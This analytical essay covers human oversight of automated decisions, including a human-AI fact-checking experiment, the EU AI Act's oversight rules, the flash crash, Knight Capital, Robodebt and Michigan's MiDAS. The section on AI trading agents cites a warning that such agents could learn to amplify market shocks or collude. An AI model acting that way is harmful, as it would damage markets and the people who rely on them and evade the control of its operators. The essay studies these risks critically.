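Participants spent around 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50%. Yet they followed the AI too little, and would have done better on average to copy its estimate whenever that was below 33% or above 69%. They mostly overrated their own findings. 29% of the statements they declared certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of radiologists, who judged their own abilities well but gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

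These results suggest that people may look less closely and still override the machine in the wrong cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply obey computers. Which error dominates seems to vary with the task and the people, so a firm can't assume that warning its reviewers against over-reliance will improve their decisions. Such a warning could easily have made the fact-checkers' decisions worse.

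### What European law asks of overseers

Lawmakers have nevertheless given human overseers a large role. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring that can deny people a loan and software that sorts job applications. Many economic uses fall outside this class. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, but an accounting agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness.

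The oversight rule itself is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, in a text that includes the amendments of July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
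- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Of the four conditions, this list covers power and knowledge fairly thoroughly but has much less on self-control and motive, apart from the item on automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises that item because the duty falls on providers, although the working context also causes the bias, and because awareness is difficult to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how many files an officer has to clear in a morning. Article 14 sets no limit on that number, though it requires oversight measures to be in keeping with the system's risks and autonomy. Article 26 requires the organisations that use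 these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for uses such as credit scoring and hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but a delay received final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules will apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Nannini and colleagues report that the standard covering human oversight was still a confidential working draft in early 2026.

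The delay also exempts more high-risk systems, because those already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank, however, could keep using a credit model introduced in November 2027 without complying, as long as it didn't significantly change the design, which gives it a reason not to improve the model.

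The Act fits AI agents even less well. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whereas an agent plans and adapts over long sequences of actions. They think its approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

### Green's criticism and the problem of blame

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight can then do harm by making a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe enough to adopt. Green argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it in the way proposed, before adopting it.

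Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but are more hopeful, citing studies in which operators caught a machine's errors and progress in understanding what helps them do so. The two positions are compatible in practice, because the four conditions can guide what to measure when gathering the evidence Green demands. An agency could plant known errors among the cases, at a realistic workload, and count how many its staff notice and correct. If they notice few, the human signature on each decision is not a safeguard.

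A cursory human review may still give the organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this role the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. For example, a company can easily dismiss a reviewer who approved a ruinous payment after looking at it for thirty seconds.

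The four conditions help to explain why that is unfair. Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control, so overseers who lack any of these aren't responsible for the outcome, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility. They warn against reading this as a theory of legal liability, which varies from country to country. Overseers in this position seem to sense that they are less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence of how overseers feel, and employers or courts may judge their responsibility differently.

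Misplaced blame also makes errors harder to correct. If the reviewer takes the blame for each failure, the firm has less reason to look for the fault in the system. And if following the machine is easier to defend than overruling it, reviewers will tend to follow it, even in the cases the firm hired them to handle.

### When adding a person lowers accuracy

Another criticism is that human overseers make decisions worse even when they are attentive and well-meaning. The second stage of the fact-checking experiment, in September 2024, tested this claim. Each new participant judged forty statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the arrangements and for the AI alone.

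| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI, in every case | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere with its estimate | 74.9% |

People who made the final decision on every statement scored one percentage point lower than the AI would have alone. That gap is small, and in the first stage people with the same help had scored 73.5%, marginally better than the AI. The finding that dividing the work helps is more robust. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, the score was 2.6 points higher than when people decided every case and 1.6 points higher than with full automation. Showing people the AI's estimates for their cases barely improved the result.

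Better AI weakens the argument for human review of single cases. Agarwal and colleagues used their findings about participants to predict, without a new experiment, the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The model alone, with web access, was right on 86.4% of statements. If people made every decision after seeing its estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour between people and the model would reach 86.7%, with people handling 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o.

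At 36,000 decisions an hour, a fall in accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0% would mean about 1,200 more mistakes every hour. Having people handle only 13.9% of cases, at thirty seconds each, would still occupy about 42 people, for a gain of 0.3 points. Anyone who insists that a human decide every case should be able to say what benefit justifies the additional mistakes.

### Accuracy on cases and control of the system

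In the experiment, having people decide more of the statements would not have increased human control of the system. Participants could decide the statements they were shown, but they couldn't alter the AI, choose which statements it decided alone, or change what counted as a correct answer. The researchers could do all of this. They measured where people did better than the AI, set the cut-offs accordingly, and could have readjusted the estimates if the statements had changed. They kept the same control in the most accurate arrangement, even though no participant saw more than half of the statements.

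Accuracy on single cases and the power to change the system are both valuable, but increasing one doesn't necessarily increase the other. Accuracy is the share of cases decided correctly by a given standard, while the power to change the system includes the power to change that standard. Suppose a bank's model turns down nearly everyone in a poor district and predicts missed payments well. A loan officer who checks the refusals one by one will find little to correct. The officer can't decide whether the bank should treat the district differently, because that decision belongs to whoever sets its lending policy.

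The reply has a limit, because people can only steer a system if they learn how it is doing. Fact-checking is unusually easy to check, since researchers can look up the answers. Even so, when Agarwal and colleagues examined twenty of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors, twelve came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. Lending is much harder to check. A borrower may take years to default, and an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the bank's records don't show the mistake. To find such mistakes, the bank has to have people investigate some of the refusals in depth, or lend to a few of the applicants its model would reject. Both options cost money, but neither requires a person to approve every loan.

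## How machine speed outruns correction

A bank that no longer reviews loans one by one can still change its credit model, but the old model keeps approving and rejecting applicants until the change is ready. The harm from a fault therefore depends on how soon people can correct it and how soon its effects become lasting.

### The correction-time inequality

To correct a fault, people have to detect it, understand it, decide what to do and act. *Correction time* is the sum of the time these steps take, counted from the first faulty decision. The *speed gap* is the difference between that sum and L, the time in which the effects become lasting. Correction comes too late when

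detecting + understanding + deciding + acting > L.

Suppose a bank's payment system makes 1,000 decisions a second and a fault makes 1% of them wrong. The system then makes ten wrong payments a second, or 27,000 if the fault takes 45 minutes to correct. If the bank can recall a payment within an hour of sending it, it can get all of them back. If it has only ten minutes, the 21,000 payments from the first 35 minutes cannot be recalled.

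Suppose staff spend 30 of the 45 minutes detecting the fault, 10 understanding it, 4 deciding what to do and 1 acting. An instant off switch would prevent 600 wrong payments, while halving the detection time would prevent 9,000. Stopping the system as soon as they detect the fault, before they understand it, would save 14 minutes and prevent 8,400. But stopping it also holds up 990 good payments a second, so staff hesitate to do it on a hunch, especially after a few false alarms.

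L often depends more on law and contracts than on the machine. A cardholder can usually dispute a charge for weeks, but after a bank transfer, a thief can empty the receiving account within minutes. L may be much longer for an economic arrangement than for any single decision. In Arthur's contest between two technologies, L was the time until one got far enough ahead that every later customer chose it.

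### When late correction makes things worse

A correction based on old information can do harm of its own. Suppose a shop suddenly has 100 cartons of eggs too many. Each day its buyer reads a stock report and adjusts the orders to remove half of the surplus it shows. If the report is *d* days old, the surplus follows this rule:

next deviation = present deviation − ½ × deviation *d* days ago.

With an up-to-date report, the surplus shrinks to 50 cartons, then 25, then 12.5. With a report three days old, the buyer does nothing for three days because the reports don't show the surplus yet. The buyer then starts cutting orders, and by the fifth day the surplus is gone. But the next three reports describe days when the shop still had too many eggs, so the buyer keeps cutting. By the eighth day the shop is 125 cartons short of its target, a shortage larger than the original surplus. The buyer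 then orders too much for the same reason.

The table shows the largest deviation in each swing, rounded to whole cartons.

| Age of the report | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | +100 | −75 | +56 | −41 |
| Three days | +100 | −125 | +150 | −178 |

The buyer follows the same rule in both cases, but the deviations die out when the delay is two days and grow when it is three.

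The ecologists Simon Levin and Robert May worked out in 1976 how strong a correction of this kind can be before the swings start to grow. With reports three days old, the buyer has to remove less than 44.5% of the reported surplus each day, and with reports ten days old, less than 15%. The limit depends on how many steps the process takes during the delay, so the same delay is more dangerous in a faster process. If the deviation changed once a second and the figures were 45 minutes old, the limit would be below 0.06% a step. People who oversee a fast process with slow information therefore have to correct it very gently, so the original error lasts longer.

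The rule describes a buyer who forgets the cuts already under way. A sensible buyer would remember them, but there is evidence that people make this mistake. John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) studied teams running a beer supply chain in a game, with simulated delays of several weeks between ordering and delivery. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and then stayed there. The teams' orders still swung widely, and their costs averaged about ten times those of a good ordering rule. Sterman found that players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

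Pausing the process helps, because figures don't go out of date while nothing is changing. This is possible for a stock exchange, which can halt trading, but not for the shop's buyer, who has no control over when customers want eggs.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

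Markets were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about twenty minutes, while selling the same number of contracts earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

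High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They avoid holding large positions, so from about 2:41 they began to sell, largely to one another. In one fourteen-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program measured volume, which rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly, so it sold faster although few new buyers had arrived. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, and the buy orders waiting in the market shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

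At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares had a second crisis. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation, and some staff then decided to stay out of the market. This was a reasonable precaution for each firm, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. Pausing for human review made the fall worse because these firms stopped buying while others kept selling.

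Most shares were back at sensible prices by about 3:00. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, that had been made at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price still bore the loss. But for the worst trades, the exchanges' power to cancel had extended L from an instant to several hours.

The pause lasted seconds, and nobody had to understand the cause of the fall to stop it. Regulators then took almost five months to publish their explanation. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the weight they gave to the fund company's program. It pointed out that the program accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran and sold more than half of its contracts as prices were rising. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large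 orders he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. Their usual behaviour added to the pressure.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital had no such pause on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes the fault in detail.

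The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning. To take part, Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted how much of an order had been filled, and had not tested Power Peg afterwards. As a result of the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer had received all the shares if anyone turned it on.

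In the last days of July, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened at 9:30 on 1 August, orders for the new programme reached all eight servers, and on the server without the new code, the switch turned on Power Peg. By the time Knight stopped the router, 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second, in 154 stocks. The firm had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

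A person working at ordinary speed could have found the fault before it cost Knight any money, even though these figures look like a clear case of a machine too fast for its owners. About an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic e-mails, 97 in all, describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

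Once trading had begun, Knight lost about $10 million for every minute it spent trying to understand the problem. It had no adequate procedure for stopping the router before investigating, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router was running. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. The switch then activated Power Peg in the old code on those servers, and the number of bad orders rose. Like the egg buyer, Knight's engineers added to the error by trying to correct it, though the egg buyer's information was out of date and the engineers had misread theirs.

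This time the exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, so L was practically zero for most of Knight's trades. To survive, Knight sold most of the company to a group of investors for $400 million, and in 2013 it merged with a competitor, Getco. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards.

### Price spikes faster than a reaction

Some price moves end before a person could begin to respond. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and six co-authors counted cases in which a share's price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction, moving by more than 0.8% in less than a second and a half. They found 18,520 of these spikes and crashes in American markets between 2006 and early 2011, or about fourteen every trading day.

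Johnson and his co-authors compared the duration of extreme market events with the roughly 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs to notice that the king is in check. Around and below that timescale, the events became much more numerous and followed a different statistical pattern. The researchers inferred that markets enter an all-machine phase when people can no longer intervene. They attributed the pattern to crowding, because a program with only milliseconds to act can use only simple strategies, so many programs end up with the same few and trade in the same direction at once. They also reported that the events became more common around the 2008 financial crisis, though they presented this as a correlation.

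Other researchers have found more ordinary causes. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined the four most volatile months of the same period. They traced most of the crashes to a type of order, allowed under American rules, that lets a trader buy or sell through a series of prices on one exchange without waiting for better offers elsewhere. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), Tobias Braun and colleagues found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events they studied. A single large order can move prices without many machines interacting, and a person might even have placed it.

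The criticism weakens the explanation much more than the observation. Nobody could have stopped a half-second crash halfway, whatever set it off, so any protection had to be in place beforehand. It is harder to say whether such events do much harm. Braun and colleagues also followed the hundred trades after each event and found that fewer than 40% of prices recovered completely in that time. The other prices may have taken longer to recover, or may have moved for a good reason. Either way, later buyers and sellers can still agree on a different price.

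### What AI trading agents may change

An AI agent built on a large language model often takes seconds or longer to reach a decision, which is slower than the trading software of 2010. If such agents widen the gap between machine speed and human correction in markets, it will probably be because people take longer to understand them or because many of them act alike.

Jonathan Hall, a former investment banker on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, has raised both possibilities. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, considered how trading systems based on neural networks, which he called "deep trading agents", could make markets more fragile. He expected their operators to understand them only partly. Milliken (2024), in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*, reported that he thought such systems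 "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock". A system that profits when prices swing could discover this by trial and error, without being instructed to cause trouble. Staff would then have to work out whether it was responding to a fall or helping to cause one, which regulators found difficult in 2010 even with months to investigate.

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets yet, though he named herding as a potential one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He was more pointed in *Principals and Agents*, a speech he gave on 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*), warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify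 market stress*), which ran out on the afternoon of the flash crash.

Two weeks later, his committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions. The report also describes a market problem that doesn't require AI. Hedge funds with a lot of borrowed money follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and their selling seems to have helped push up French borrowing costs in the autumn, with little knock-on effect in Britain. Since traders who act alike can amplify a fall in prices even at human speed, the open question is how much AI adds.

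Central banks have begun to test this. In April 2026, Breeden told the same parliamentary committee, which had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, that the Bank was running simulations and would look especially at herding that might deepen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced an experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in which agents based on large language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated financial market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

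BIS's outline of *Project Logos* includes a comparison of language-model agents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the language-model agents behave alike, whether they amplify a shock when the market is under stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. Fixed-rule programs already produced a crash in 2010, so if the language-model agents sell together no more often than the simpler ones, regulators have less reason to treat them as a new danger. The project was still under way when BIS announced these aims, so it cannot yet settle the question.

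An earlier experiment gives some reason for optimism. In the US Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) gave language models a classic laboratory test of herding. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did and then decides whether to trade. The models relied on their own hints more than people had, and followed the crowd less. They did herd in some versions of the test, when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

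This experiment tests whether agents copy one another, but agents could also act alike without copying. If a hundred funds use the same model and it classifies a piece of news as bad, all hundred may sell at once, each relying only on its own analysis. A fund that watched only its own agent would see a sensible decision, like the reviewer who saw only one of the vending machine's discounts. Project Logos should be more informative here, since it has many agents in one market and looks for the sources of correlated behaviour.

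Hall's concern is also about time. If an exchange pauses trading for five seconds after such a sell-off, and the agents read the same news in the same way when trading resumes, they may start selling again and the pause will have changed very little. In 2010, it helped that other traders used the pause to reconsider and came back to buy.

### Why prices recovered in 2010

People had a financial incentive to reverse the flash crash. Anyone who bought shares in a healthy company at half the usual price would profit when the price recovered, and each purchase helped it recover. No single authority had to decide what the right prices were.

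The low prices that afternoon were far from locked in by any of the three tests. Any investor with money could help raise them and had an incentive to. Changing them took no new equipment or agreement among customers, and they lasted for minutes. Later buying could not undo the trades themselves, but the exchanges had the authority to cancel trades and used it within hours. Regulators spent years afterwards on new safeguards to prevent another crash, but the prices had recovered long before.

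Timing helped as well. American mutual funds use closing prices, set at 4:00 p.m., to value the shares that investors buy and sell. If the same fall had begun at 3:50, funds might have used badly distorted prices that day, and people would have had about ten minutes to prevent it. L would have been much shorter, even with the machines trading at the same speed, because other decisions depended on the closing prices.

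Knight's losses and its change of ownership lasted. But its customers could send their orders to other firms, and American share trading continued under the same rules. Neither event led anyone to rebuild a business around the faulty decisions, the way shops in the town with the shopping agent rebuilt theirs around the agent's technical standard.

Mistakes are unusually easy to correct in financial markets, because everyone can see the prices and somebody can profit from a wrong one. But when a software error stops a household's benefit payments, few people outside the household will notice, and nobody profits by restoring the money.

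## How long institutions take to correct automated decisions

Welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan have used software to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. Each agency falsely or unlawfully accused at least tens of thousands of people and took years to put things right. Neither system was fast by the standards of share trading, so most of the delay came from how slowly people responded.

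The delay in correcting automated decisions has three parts: the time from the first harm until a responsible authority publicly accepts that the decisions were wrong, from then until the decisions stop, and from then until the victims get back what they lost. A payment firm can stop and repair a fault within the same hour, but in welfare the last part can take longer than the first two combined.

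### How Robodebt created debts by averaging

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme later called Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover past overpayments of social security. People on benefits had reported their earnings each fortnight, and the department had set their payments accordingly. The new system took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights of a longer period (*income averaging*), and compared the result with what each person had reported.

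Suppose a student works for half the year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then studies for the other 13 on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The student truthfully reports no earnings while studying. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the system calculates that the student should have received only A$100 a fortnight, and a debt of A$5,200 appears. The student really owes nothing. (The benefit rules here are invented to keep the arithmetic short.)

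Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that it is unlikely to be accurate for people who don't work standard full-time hours. Errors are especially likely for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The person then had to explain the discrepancy. Anyone who did not supply enough information owed the calculated amount, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. The department collected the debts by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and drawing on bank accounts.

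The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a summary of an earlier judgment in the same case. The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw in assuming that people on benefits earn a constant income, since many plainly do not.

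### Warnings that settled one debt at a time

Many people saw the problem with Robodebt. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the party that was in opposition at the time, lists victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts among those whose concerns ministers dismissed or ignored for almost five years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous decisions by the tribunal that hears benefit appeals. The government also had legal advice that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income.

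Each of the tribunal's decisions concerned a single person, so they did not stop the scheme. After a tribunal cancels one debt, the department can still calculate the next in the same way. A loan officer who corrects one refusal has the same problem, which the tribunal faced even with legal authority, time and a good understanding of the rules.

In Beach's view, the scheme's unlawfulness was certainly clear by 2017, if not in March 2015, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years. If it had issued debts to its 433,000 people at an even pace over 52 months, about 250,000 of them would have received their debts in those two and a half years. The true number may be higher, because the scheme began as a pilot and grew.

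Robodebt persisted, but it did not meet the tests for lock-in used for the shopping agent. Ministers could end it without anyone else's agreement or new equipment. They lacked a motive to do so because it had begun as a budget measure, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found. Every false debt looked like money saved. Unlike in the flash crash, the people best placed to correct the error gained by leaving it alone.

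The scheme ended soon after the matter reached the Federal Court. Victims began a class action on 19 November 2019, and according to the court's judgments, the scheme ended that month. According to the government's statement, it ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found in late 2019 that it was unlawful.

### A settlement that had to be reopened

Refunds followed fairly soon. By the time the two sides settled the Robodebt class action in 2020, the government had returned A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had taken. It also agreed to pay A$112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. Murphy approved the settlement, which he considered very favourable to the victims. He called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful.

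That evidence emerged later, after a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, in August 2022. The commission received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard from 115 witnesses, according to the preface to its report, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), two victims then sought to appeal against the settlement because neither they nor their lawyers had seen important documents when they agreed to it.

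In June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 orders and approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation. He also let the victims add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly act beyond their powers. The government settled without admitting liability. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individually assessed claims from mid-2028, when the earliest debts will be about thirteen years old.

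The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected. Nobody owed that money, so giving it up was not much of a cost. The refunds and settlements together come to about A$1.4 billion.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

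Michigan's unemployment agency was in financial trouble when it automated. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a recession that raised the state's unemployment rate to 15.3%, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Its new $47 million system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. It also searched six years of old claims, so some accusations concerned benefits from as far back as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

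Late in 2016 the agency re-examined some of these cases with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud up to August 2015. The agency had reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%.

The 93% error rate applies only to the system's fraud findings, fewer than half of which had been reviewed at that point. Even if every unreviewed finding had been correct, the error rate would still have been 39%. A complete review later covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people, and Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) puts the share of reversals at 85%. A reversal did not always mean that the original payment had been right. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) attributed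 only 5% of reversals to the absence of an overpayment, so some of the others may have involved honest mistakes.

MiDAS issued accusations slowly enough for people to check each one before it went out. The 62,784 cases between October 2013 and August 2015 averaged about 130 per working day. If a careful review took an hour, seventeen full-time staff could have examined them all. Michigan chose to save that expense and later had to review the cases.

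Michigan's disputed findings end in August 2015, more than a year before the agency's review made the error rate public. In the meantime, the state's auditor general identified the problem, according to a legislator quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. When Michigan stopped making these findings, it protected future claimants, but people already falsely accused still had to wait for someone to review their cases.

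By August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its announcement *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Compensation for how the state had treated people took much longer. Claimants had sued in 2015, alleging among other things that the state had taken their property without due process. The state contested the case until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek monetary compensation. The Michigan Department of Attorney General (2022) announced a settlement that October, which Michigan Public (2022) put at $20 million. According to the Ford School, the wait for the settlement was nearly nine years.

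Michigan corrected one use of its MiDAS software but kept the system. Between January 2020 and December 2022, rules in MiDAS helped the state's unemployment agency close most of 2.1 million fraud investigations, according to an audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. About 800,000 were still open at the end of that period, and in nearly 80% of those the agency had made no payments on the claims. Some of these claims were presumably fraudulent, but for an honest claimant, an investigation that never finishes has much the same effect as a false finding of fraud.

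### Fourteen years to build a trading record

Regulators had strong reasons to act after the flash crash of May 2010. The crash was highly public, and nobody in authority stood to gain from another. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* reported that none of the existing market-wide safeguards had been triggered that day.

Regulators began responding soon after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Twenty days later, on 26 May, the SEC proposed a *consolidated audit trail*, a single record of every order and trade in American shares and options. On 10 June it approved temporary trading halts for individual shares, according to a bulletin by the law firm White & Case. The official explanation of the crash took almost five months.

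The permanent version of those halts took much longer to arrive. The exchanges filed a plan for price limits on single shares in April 2011, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plans* (2012), and the SEC approved it on 31 May 2012. Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*, expected it to start in February 2013. It began with the largest companies on 8 April 2013 and was due to reach the rest on 8 October, according to an SEC bulletin. Knight Capital's router malfunctioned between the approval and the start. Price limits might not have reduced the firm's losses much, though, because few of the stocks it traded had moved far in price.

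The audit trail took longest. It was meant to spare regulators from piecing together market events from separate records, a process that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls cumbersome, slow and prone to error. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) lists the early steps. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, to agree on a design. They submitted a plan in 2014, replaced it in 2015 and won approval in November 2016. They chose a contractor in 2017 and replaced it in 2019. Brokers started reporting in June 2020, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*, and the exchanges told the SEC in July 2024 that the system was complete.

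By then trading had outgrown the 2016 plan, which expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. The system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated that the system would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The SEC has also let the exchanges remove names, addresses and other personal details to protect privacy, so regulators still rely partly on a request system from the late 1980s to find out who was trading.

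In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, with comments due by 25 January 2027. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that most clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds. At the rate Knight's router was trading, it could make about 150 trades in that time, and no one could tell from the timestamps whether those trades came before or after another firm's.

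### The three intervals side by side

The measure applies directly to the welfare cases, but it has to be adapted for 6 May because share prices recovered within the hour. In that case, "stopping" means having a safeguard against a repeat, and "repair" means giving regulators the records they had lacked.

| Case | First harm to recognition | Recognition to stopping | Stopping to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
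| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | Weeks | About 1 year for most refunds; 7 years or more for the later compensation |
| MiDAS | About 3 years | Stopped over a year before recognition | 2 years for refunds; nearly 9 for compensation |
| US share trading | 20 days at most | 15 days for a stopgap; over 3 years for limits on all shares | Nearly 11 more years for the audit trail |

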